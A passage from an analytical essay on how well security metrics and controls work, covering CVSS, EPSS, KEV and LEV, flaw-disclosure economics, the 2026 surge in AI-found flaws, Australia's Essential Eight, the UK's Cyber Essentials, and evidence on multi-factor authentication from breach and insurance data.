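The other complaint is that too many organisations misuse the base score by treating it as their own risk. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports this argument from Spring and several co-authors, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Some organisations had little choice because, according to FIRST, card-payment rules have since 2007 required merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD assigns it the worst-case score of 10.0. The rule could therefore require a merchant to fix a flaw with no published details, but not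 one that scores 3.9 and that criminals are already using.

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing the score with a decision tree. A team answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is, and the answers lead to an action, such as fixing it immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. This removes the doubtful arithmetic and lets the team see which answer led to the decision. But like a rating of high or medium, it gives no figure for how much risk the fix removes.

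### Do attackers use the flaws with high scores?

A severity score could still be a useful proxy if attackers preferred severe flaws. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), an early version of a 2014 journal article, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this with a case-control study. Doctors use this method to learn, for example, whether smoking causes lung cancer, by comparing patients who have the cancer with similar people who don't. Allodi and Massacci's cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit, which they compared with flaws that had similar characteristics.

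In the sample of 1,249 flaws from the national database, attackers had exploited 5% of the 960 with medium or high scores and 1.4% of those with low scores, so the score carries some information about exploitation. But a team that fixed all 960 would have fixed 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, compared with about 40 if it had picked 960 flaws at random.

Where a flaw turned up mattered much more. Attackers had exploited 76% of the flaws in "exploit kits", packages of attack tools that criminals sell to each other, compared with about 10% of a sample of flaws with published attack code. These figures depend on what Symantec could detect, so they describe mass crime better than targeted spying.

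Two measures help to compare rules of this kind. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule flags, and efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws. A rule flags 4,000 flaws, and 320 of these are among the 500. Its coverage is 320/500, or 64%, and its efficiency is 320/4,000, or 8%. Picking 4,000 flaws at random would give an average coverage of 40% and an average efficiency of 5%, so the rule is better than chance, but 92% of the fixes it calls for are for flaws that attackers don't exploit.

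Fixing 64% of the exploited flaws doesn't prevent 64% of break-ins. A firm whose software contains 25 of the 500 would fix about 16 and leave nine, and an attacker may need only one. Coverage also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against a million machines.

### Predicting the next thirty days

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine learning model updates the estimates daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age and description, its CVSS characteristics, online discussion of it and any public attack code.

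The first version of EPSS already did better than severity scores. In the test data of *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 9 gave a coverage of 25% (the share of exploited flaws that were fixed) and an efficiency of 8.5% (the share of fixed flaws that were exploited). Attackers had exploited 4.2% of all the flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules that each required about the same amount of work.

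| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS, version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

A broader CVSS rule could reach 82% coverage only by flagging 110,000 flaws, while EPSS reached the same coverage by flagging fewer than 14,000.

This is strong evidence that EPSS predicts exploitation better than CVSS, which was never intended to predict it. But EPSS's developers ran the test themselves, and outsiders can't repeat it because FIRST does not release the underlying data or the model. The data come from a small number of companies that monitor their customers' networks, so EPSS mainly predicts attacks that those companies can see. It also counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so a flaw that criminals try to exploit everywhere could get a high score even if every firm had already fixed it. EPSS does not account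 for the damage an attack would do or the controls a firm has in place.

A simpler guide is a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). The best-known one comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government systems. CISA includes a flaw only if attackers have exploited it, a remedy exists and it affects systems that the government or critical infrastructure uses. Federal agencies must then fix it, usually within two weeks. In December 2024, CISA's list had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of the flaws on the CVE list. These flaws clearly deserve attention, but a flaw may be missing from the list only because nobody has noticed an attack.

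EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input. Its designers left it out because, when they included it, the model gave a low score to every flaw without a recorded attack and stopped predicting new attacks. As a result, a flaw can have a low EPSS score even after it has been attacked, so FIRST tells users to trust evidence of an attack over the score.

### Adding up old predictions

The paper by Mell and Spring proposes a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to fill the gap between the two. (This is the same Spring who criticised CVSS.) It uses a flaw's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed attackers exploiting it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the scores at the start of each 30-day period, the formula is

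LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

with a smaller weight for the last period if it is shorter than 30 days. The product is the chance that the flaw escaped exploitation in every period. For the WordPress flaw, no single score was higher than 16%, but 20 periods together gave an LEV of 70%.

Mell and Spring call the result a lower bound because attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again, but repeated use can also make the result too high. Suppose 100 flaws each have an EPSS score of 5%, and attackers use only the same five every month. The scores match the share of flaws exploited each month. After 20 months, however, the LEV of each flaw is 64%, which implies that attackers have exploited about 64 of them rather than five.

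Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify errors if it wrongly treats the periods as independent, and that nobody knows its margin of error. NIST has asked companies for data to test it. Until someone does, LEV is better for finding flaws that deserve a second look than for estimating how many flaws attackers have exploited. It also can't replace a KEV list. Even when they included every flaw with an LEV above 10%, they caught less than 60% of CISA's list.

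Their results also show how much the exploited share depends on which flaws people count.

| Flaws counted | Estimated share exploited |
|---|---|
| Published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
| Published since February 2022 | 4.7% |
| Published since April 2021 | 8.7% |
| All flaws on the CVE list | 14.6% |

Older flaws have had more time to attract attackers, but the older EPSS scores behind these estimates are also less accurate.

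### Does finding flaws make software safer?

All these methods assume that people should look for flaws and fix them. The security consultant Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). When a researcher announces a flaw, the vendor usually releases a fix at the same time, but many users take months to install it. Meanwhile, criminals can read about the flaw, which they might never have found if the researcher had kept quiet.

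Let C_pub be the losses from attacks after the announcement, and C_priv the losses while only a few criminals know the secret. Let p be the probability that criminals would find the flaw by themselves. Announcing it costs C_pub, and keeping quiet costs p × (C_priv + C_pub) on average, since the secret would eventually come out. Announcing it is therefore better only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

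If public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones $1 million, p has to be higher than 10/11, or about 91%.

Rescorla had no direct data on p and looked for signs that researchers were running out of flaws to find. If a program has only a few flaws, each fix removes a sizeable share of them, so new discoveries should become rarer, and two people will often find the same flaw. If the supply is practically endless, discoveries continue at the same rate and p is close to zero. Using a government database from May 2003, Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39, and found no clear decline in any of them. Pooled data on many more programs, analysed in a way that exaggerated any decline, suggested that finding half of the flaws would take about three years.

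This was weak evidence that finding flaws achieves nothing, as Rescorla recognised. If FreeBSD's 39 flaws had split into 23 in the first half of the period and 16 in the second, the rate would have fallen by 30%. Even if the underlying rate were constant, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. On a mailing list, another engineer objected that people tend to find the same flaws, which would make p higher. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

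*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), the OpenBSD study discussed at MetriCon, tested Rescorla's conclusion with better data. The government database often failed to record that old versions of a program had a flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead traced 140 flaws through OpenBSD's source code to find when each one first appeared. Of these, 87 were already present in the May 1998 version, the first one studied. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second half, a drop too large to put down to chance.

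The number of old flaws left in OpenBSD was apparently falling, though slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of them, and about a third were still undiscovered at the end of the study, according to one statistical model. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful about security, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, other programs probably wouldn't either. The improvement they found is much weaker evidence about other programs than a lack of improvement would have been.

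*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell in both programs, but newly written code was not clearly safer than before. Part of the fall may be due to people having had less time to find flaws in recent versions.

None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, which other research suggests strongly affects how many are found. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, concluded from a decade of data that outside factors affect the rate of discovery much more than the quality of the software does. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of flaws fixed at Mozilla rose and fell with the number of people fixing them.

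Rescorla asked whether the losses prevented are greater than the losses caused by announcing flaws. Even a real decline in flaws would not answer this, because the answer requires data on break-ins, and neither side had much.

### The surge of 2026

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

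If the share stayed at 1.4%, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as in the previous year. 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while 1.4% of the previous year's total is less than 700. The number of victims need not have doubled, since attackers may have switched from old flaws to new ones. Mell and Spring cite an estimate that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old.

The doubled count does little to show whether software became less safe. Most of the flaws that AI found could have been there for years, in which case the software is no less safe than before and people just know about more of its flaws. Programmers may also be releasing more code, with more flaws in it. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) warned that the CVE list is an uncontrolled collection of reports from researchers with different goals. The list is therefore not a random sample of the flaws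 that exist.

AI changes the quantities in Rescorla's argument. If criminals can run similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws themselves, which raises p and makes keeping quiet more dangerous. They may also do more damage before anyone notices. If secret attacks did as much damage as public ones, announcing a flaw would be better once p exceeded 50%, compared with 91% in the earlier example. But AI may also help criminals turn an announcement into a working attack before most users have installed the fix, which raises C_pub and strengthens the case for silence. Finding more flaws is therefore most likely to be worthwhile where fixes reach users quickly. How quickly a firm installs fixes also helps predict its insurance claims.

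Finding a flaw protects users only after they install a fix, and fixing has been slow so far. The AI developer Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The true share may be higher if the ledger is missing some fixes, and many of the reports may be recent.

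AI could make flaw counts more informative by letting developers keep the search effort constant. Ozment and Schechter couldn't account for effort in OpenBSD because nobody recorded how many hours volunteers spent searching it. A developer knows how much it spends on an AI search, so it could run the same model with the same budget on every new release. If the model found 40 flaws in one release and ten in the next, the developer would have good evidence that the program had become harder for that model to break. A stronger model might still find hundreds more, and the developer would need records of break-ins to learn whether its customers were any safer.

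## Short lists of controls said to stop most intrusions

Another way to measure controls is to review past break-ins and ask what would have stopped them. Government agencies have used such reviews to draw up short lists of basic measures, often claiming that these would have stopped a high percentage of intrusions. The best-known figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, which said that four measures would have stopped at least 85% of the intrusions it handled in 2011.

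### Four measures and 85% of intrusions

The four measures, which came first in a list of 35, were to let computers run only approved programs, update applications promptly, update operating systems promptly, and give administrator rights to as few people as possible. According to ASD's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), at least 85% of the 2011 intrusions involved "unsophisticated techniques" that the four measures together would have mitigated.

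ASD did the counting itself and did not give the total for 2011, saying only that its operations centre had handled "thousands" of intrusions since early 2010. It also did not explain how its analysts decided whether a measure would have worked. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its case files secret, but outsiders could not check its judgments without them. The count also left out intrusions that nobody noticed, which probably included more of the sophisticated ones. If ASD handled 1,000 intrusions and missed another 500 that the four measures would not have stopped, the measures would have stopped 850 out of 1,500, or 57%.

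The claim soon changed. The government made the four measures compulsory for its agencies in April 2013, according to OpenGov Asia. ASD's official explanation, *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, states that the four measures "will mitigate at least 85% of the intrusion techniques" that the agency responds to. The original finding was about the share of intrusions in 2011, whereas this is a prediction about the share of techniques. Measures that stop 17 of 20 techniques stop 85% of techniques, but if attackers use the other three in 60% of intrusions, the measures stop only 40% of intrusions.

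In 2017 ASD expanded the list to the Essential Eight. It added limits on macros (small programs inside Office documents), safer settings for applications such as web browsers, multi-factor authentication and regular backups. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* explains that ASD wanted the list to cover more than targeted intrusions. The 2011 count did not cover the four additions, and backups limit the damage from intrusions but don't stop them. Yet the software company Ivanti, in *Comply with the Australian Signals Directorate*, tells customers that adopting the eight will "reduce cyber security risks by 85%".

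Even if the original count was right, losses could fall by much less than 85%. If 85 simple intrusions cost $100,000 each and 15 sophisticated ones cost $5 million each, stopping all the simple ones prevents only about 10% of the losses.

### Attackers who find another way in

The 85% also assumes that attackers give up when a measure blocks them. Suppose that 100 attackers would each have broken in, and that the list blocks 85 of them. If half of the 85 find another way in, there are 42.5 intrusions from this group and 15 from the attackers whom the list never blocked. That makes 57.5 intrusions instead of 100, a reduction of 42.5%. If the list blocks a share b of attackers, and a share d of those get in by another route, then

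Reduction = b × (1 − d)

If the controls initially block 85% of intrusion attempts, they reduce intrusions by about 64% when a quarter of the blocked attackers find another way in, and by 8.5% when nine in ten do.

A review of past cases cannot reveal d, because the attackers in those cases never needed a second route. It is probably higher for spies than for ordinary criminals, who can move on to an easier victim, and ASD's figure was about targeted intrusions. An attacker who uses simple techniques may also be able to use better ones. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Anne W recalls that the attacks that led to the NCSC's own list were carried out by capable attackers with techniques that "were not cutting-edge". Such attackers have no reason to use a harder method while a simple one works. But a second attempt takes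 them time and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

### Cyber Essentials and the 98.5%

The UK launched its list, Cyber Essentials, in 2014. It has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. An organisation can get a certificate by assessing itself, or a "Plus" certificate if an outsider also tests its systems. The NCSC's forerunner chose the five after investigating attacks on "several large organisations" and judging that one or more of the controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Several cases are little evidence for a national scheme, so the government paid for a larger test.

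*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) describes that test. The team drew 200 flaws at random from 10,488 on the CVE list for 2013 and 2014, then interviewed four real firms (a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business) and modelled their networks. Of the 200 flaws, 137 were relevant to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each flaw.

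| Judgment | Flaws | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The first two rows add up to 98.5%. But 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws depended on the vendor to release a fix, and the firm would remain exposed until it did.

Official accounts have dropped this distinction. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) says that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws. That figure comes from an earlier report on the same project, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), where it covers only flaws relevant to the four firms and includes partial mitigation. Of all 200 flaws, the controls fully mitigated 131 (65.5%) and partly mitigated another 61.

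Woods and Seymour give two reasons in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* why the 98.5% is not the share of attacks that Cyber Essentials stops. The test assumed that firms install fixes promptly, which many don't, and it used a random sample of flaws, whereas attackers choose which ones to exploit. An attacker who picked one of the 137 flaws at random would fail 98.5% of the time if vendors had released every fix and the firms had installed them. Until the missing fixes arrived, only the 95 fully mitigated flaws would be reliably closed, so the attacker would fail only 69% of the time. An attacker who looked for an open flaw might find one of the two that the controls could not deal with, and succeed every time. Since attackers exploit only about 5% of published flaws, perhaps seven of the 137 mattered in practice, and the overall percentage doesn't show how well the controls worked against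 those seven.

Such and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They claimed only that the controls work well against remote attackers using ready-made tools, and they excluded phishing, dishonest employees and targeted attacks. They also compared the five controls with having no controls, in which case none of the flaws was mitigated. Few firms start with no controls, since most new computers come with a firewall and protection against malicious software. In DSIT's evaluation, certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls even without the scheme.

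### Forty-five real breaches

One of the researchers later helped test the scheme against actual break-ins. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained 50 incident reports from a security company, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of these, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that led to the harm, and marked the points where a control could have blocked the next step.

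In the first phase of the attack, the five controls would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases, or 38%. The other 28 also required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or monitoring. When the researchers looked only at the earliest steps of that phase, the number rose to 25 cases, or 56%, which is still far below 98.5%.

The two studies also differ on which controls matter most. Prompt updates contributed most in the study of flaws but were relevant in only 19 of the 45 breaches, while firewalls and secure settings were each relevant in 39. Much of this difference comes from the samples, because a sample of software flaws makes updates look important, whereas many of the breaches began with a phishing email.

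A sample of breaches can make controls look worse than they are, because it leaves out the attacks they prevented. If the five controls stop 900 of 1,000 attacks on firms that use them, investigators see only the 100 that got through. But hindsight can make controls look better. Badva and colleagues, like ASD, knew how each attack had unfolded and did not consider what the attacker would have done if a control had blocked it.

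### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance claims are an outcome measure, so they should be better evidence than either study. UK organisations with a turnover of less than £20 million can get £25,000 of free cyber insurance when they certify under Cyber Essentials. According to DSIT, the NCSC reported that certified organisations had made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In 2024 the NCSC raised the figure to 92%, citing the provider of the free insurance. The cyber security minister cited the 92% in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme improves security, saying "we can now prove that it does".

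These announcements did not give the number of organisations or claims, so nobody can tell how much of the figure is chance. If the certified group would have made 25 claims at the uncertified group's rate, five actual claims would be a reduction of 80%. Two would be a reduction of 92%, but a difference of three claims could easily be chance.

The organisations also chose whether to certify. In DSIT's survey, 76% of certified organisations said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls, so they may already have been more careful than uncertified ones. DSIT acknowledges that it could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones, did not survey a random sample of certified organisations, and did not measure attacks.

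Organisations may also differ in how readily they claim. Some certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they already had a larger policy elsewhere, and they would probably claim on that one. Suppose 100 organisations in each group suffer an attack, and 50 of the uncertified organisations claim on this policy but only ten of the certified ones do. Certified organisations would then make 80% fewer claims even if the controls prevented no attacks. This is an extreme case, and the controls probably do prevent some attacks, but we can't separate the two effects using the published figure.

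A randomised trial could show whether certification itself reduces insurance claims. The government could recruit willing firms, pay to certify a random half of them, and give them all the same insurance. If 1% of uncertified firms claimed each year and certification cut that rate by 92%, a one-year trial with about 1,000 firms in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. More than 31,000 organisations certified in the year to February 2024, so a trial of this size looks feasible.

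Break-ins at certified organisations are consistent with the insurance figure, since a 92% reduction still leaves some, but they raise doubts about what a certificate guarantees. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis prompted by several such break-ins, examined the scheme's questions and tests and concluded that neither type of certificate could serve as independent assurance.

### The case for a short list

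The CIS Controls, from the Center for Internet Security, are a much longer list, with 18 controls divided into more than 150 safeguards. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) considered them when it needed a standard for local governments. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* praises the list's priorities but says that implementing the whole list would be a "vast and costly amount of work" for most local governments.

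CACR therefore looked for studies that could show which safeguards to keep. It rejected many sources, including government ones, because they had published nothing about their methods. That left the Center for Internet Security's own Community Defense Model, a Microsoft report and the Essential Eight. Each safeguard got a point for every study that supported it, and the twelve with the most points became the new standard.

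Points of this kind can suggest an order of work, but they don't measure how many attacks the twelve safeguards prevent. The Community Defense Model matches safeguards with known attack techniques, so a percentage from it would be a share of techniques, like ASD's later claim. The order is also debatable, because the twelve do not include promptly updating ordinary software, which took two of the first four places on ASD's list.

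Even a debatable ranking of controls helps an organisation that doesn't know where to start. A council with one part-time technician cannot put 150 safeguards in place this year, and without priorities it might begin with the least useful. When partners suggested many additions to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC kept to five controls, partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive, according to its *Cyber Essentials brochure*.

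To decide which controls to adopt first, an organisation needs to know only which ones help more than others, and rankings based on insurance claims now provide some evidence on that. The exact percentage by which the controls reduce risk may not matter much if they are cheap. DSIT estimates that organisations with fewer than ten staff spend an average of £1,894 on certification and the controls. A firm that spends this much and expects to lose £5,000 a year to attacks would recover the cost within a year if the scheme prevented 38% of the loss. A firm that expects to lose £1,000 a year would not recover the cost in that time even if the scheme prevented all of the loss, though it might win contracts that require a certificate.

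### Agencies that had to comply

A list can only help organisations that follow it. Since July 2022 the Australian government has required its agencies to implement all of the Essential Eight to "Maturity Level 2", the second-highest level on ASD's scale, according to ASD's *Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture November 2023* (2023). ASD, which checks progress mainly by surveying the agencies, reported that 15% had reached the required level in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) and 22% in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026).

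Part of the reason is that ASD made the requirements stricter in November 2023, so an agency could lose its level without changing anything. ASD began to require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and the share of agencies at Level 2 for that control fell from 54% to 23%, according to TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change*. By 2025 the share had risen to 34%, while 81% of agencies met the requirement on macros, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. Old systems that cannot support the newer controls were an obstacle for 59% of agencies.

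Woods and Seymour conclude that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. The 54% figure supports their conclusion, since more than half of those agencies had a form of multi-factor authentication that ASD no longer considered good enough. But ASD's response suggests that a rule can also specify how to run a control, if the regulator keeps the rule up to date and accepts that compliance will fall after each update.

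ASD could test its own list by comparing break-ins at compliant and non-compliant agencies. It would need complete incident reports, but many agencies do not report their incidents, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Agencies that comply may also notice and report more of their break-ins, which would distort the comparison.

In 2026 ASD announced ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight. It drops the maturity levels, and organisations will report on their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. If ASD had better incident reports, it could use those results to see in which areas stronger security is associated with fewer break-ins.

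## Multi-factor authentication and the evidence from breaches and insurance claims

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second check at login, has better field data than almost any other control, but the results seem to conflict. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated that MFA cut break-ins to Microsoft business accounts by 99%. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published the same year by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, found that firms with MFA were only about 31% less likely to make a claim than firms without it, and that ten other measures were associated with larger reductions.

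### Break-ins to accounts

Microsoft can't count break-ins directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody, and the company has too many accounts to inspect them all. Meyer and colleagues, who all worked there, borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how many people inject drugs. Specialists examined business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed that some had been broken into. The researchers then used a random sample of accounts to estimate what share of all break-ins the specialists had caught, and divided the confirmed number by that share to estimate the total.

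| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share caught | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts affected | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The last row gives a reduction of 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. But accounts without MFA had only ten times as many confirmed break-ins, and the two groups were of similar size (these figures imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without). If the specialists had caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. The higher figure depends on the estimate that they missed a far larger share of the break-ins to accounts without MFA.

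The researchers also examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. In 7,861 cases, an attacker tried the stolen password on an account with MFA, and MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases when the second proof was a code sent by text message, and in about 1% when it came from Microsoft's app. Confounding is less of a concern here than in the main comparison, where employers decide which accounts have MFA and careful employers may also protect their accounts in other ways. These attackers already had the password, so most of them would probably have got in without MFA, however careful the employer was.

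In 2020 Microsoft publicised a different figure, that 99.9% of compromised accounts did not use MFA. That figure depends on the share of all accounts that use MFA. If only one account in 1,000 had MFA, and MFA gave no protection, 99.9% of compromised accounts would still lack it.

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google and New York University examined how the result depends on the attacker. They studied more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in 2018. Google asks for further proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, and the researchers counted how often hijackers failed to provide it.

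| What Google asked for | Automated bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tap on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| A code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| The phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |

Phishers often know the victim's phone number because they ask for it on the same fake page as the password. The figures for targeted attacks come from only 453 challenges to the hijackers of 214 accounts, so their margins of error are wide, at plus or minus nine percentage points for the tap and six for the text message. They are also rates for a single challenge, and some successful attackers faced as many as nine. If each text-message challenge independently stopped 76% of attempts, an attacker who tried three times would have a 56% chance of getting in.

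Google and Microsoft were both testing their own products and would have been reluctant to publish a failure. Still, their results agree fairly well, and a stolen password is less useful to an attacker who also needs the victim's phone.

### Claims by firms

Marsh McLennan compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted paid claims and formal notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each question, it divided the share of firms answering "no" that had a claim by the share of firms answering "yes" that had one. A ratio of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to make a claim.

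| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, which protects individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
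| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | not given |

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour describe MFA as the least effective of the eleven controls Marsh McLennan listed. But Marsh McLennan listed only its ten strongest questions and then added MFA separately, so controls it left out may have done worse.

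The results for the individual MFA questions are inconsistent. Requiring MFA for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25, but the ratio was 0.85 for requiring it for administrators and 0.84 for sensitive data. Taken literally, firms that required MFA for administrators were about 18% more likely to make a claim than firms that didn't. Marsh McLennan treats a ratio below one as no discernible effect. It gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which of these differences could be due to chance.

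### Why 99% can become 31%

Accounts without MFA suffered break-ins about 127 times as often as accounts with it, but firms without it made claims only 1.44 times as often. Much of this gap would remain even if MFA worked perfectly, because many attackers get in without a stolen password, such as through a software flaw or a badly configured server. If a share s of claims starts with a stolen password and MFA stops 99% of those attacks, it prevents 0.99 × s of all claims. We would expect Marsh McLennan's 31% reduction in claims if s were about 31%.

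That share is plausible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports that IBM attributed 16% of breaches in 2023 to phishing, more than to any other cause. MFA also stops some attackers who guess passwords or buy leaked ones, but it does nothing against a phishing email that installs malicious software.

Patchy rollout can produce a similar gap. Take a firm with 1,000 accounts and apply Microsoft's rates, assuming that break-ins happen independently.

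| Accounts with MFA | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | Almost 100% |
| 900 | 1.1 | 66% |
| All 1,000 | 0.08 | 8% |

Protecting 900 accounts prevents 89% of the break-ins but cuts the chance of having any by only about a third. If one break-in is enough to cause a claim, a firm that leaves out a tenth of its accounts loses most of the benefit. Marsh McLennan explains its result this way, and the ratio did rise from 1.25 for remote logins alone to 1.44 for all three uses of MFA. But 1.44 is still far from the ratio expected from the table for complete coverage, so either those firms still had gaps or attackers found other routes.

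Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's clients are large organisations that face more capable attackers. This alone can't explain much, because even codes sent by text message stopped 76% of the targeted attacks on Google accounts, a ratio of about four. Capable attackers could lower the ratio to 1.44 only if they often avoided the login page or kept trying until a challenge failed.

The other routes and the gaps in coverage therefore probably explain most of the difference. A firm that reads "99%" on a brochure should apply it only to its risk from stolen passwords.

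### Confounding in the claims data

Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so its ratios also reflect any other differences between firms that have a control and firms that don't. For example, industry could affect the ratios. In Marsh McLennan's figures, 83% of manufacturers had advanced endpoint security, compared with only 63% of educational organisations. In the same year, 7.0% of manufacturers and 18.8% of educational organisations had an incident.

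If a sample had 1,000 manufacturers and 1,000 schools and universities, and endpoint security did nothing, the 540 organisations without it would have about 81 incidents, or 15.1%, and the 1,460 with it would have about 177, or 12.1%. The rate without it would be 1.25 times the rate with it, only because schools and universities make up a larger share of the unprotected group. An analyst could remove this distortion by comparing manufacturers only with manufacturers. The true mix of industries would probably distort the ratio less, since these two had the lowest and highest incident rates of the four that Marsh McLennan reported. But firms also differ in other ways, and a few such differences together could produce a ratio of 1.44, though they would have to be much larger to produce 5.58.

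The two results on software updates also look confounded. A seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws had a ratio of 2.19, while the same target for critical flaws, which are worse, had a ratio of only 1.57. Only 24% of firms set the stricter high-severity target, and they are probably more diligent about everything else too. Some of the extra benefit may still be real, because firms that fix high-severity flaws within a week presumably fix critical ones as quickly.

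Woods and Böhme built a causal model for this kind of problem. It treats a firm's level of security as something that can't be observed directly, and evidence such as questionnaire answers and network scan results as symptoms of it. A symptom can predict claims very well without causing or preventing any. A firm that adopts a seven-day target because of the 2.19 ratio, and changes nothing else, should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the ratio suggests.

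Confounding can also make a control look worse than it is. Marsh McLennan notes that firms without certain controls, including MFA, were more likely to be refused insurance. If insurers accept a firm without MFA only because its other defences are unusually good, the firms without MFA in the claims data will be better defended than is typical of firms without MFA.

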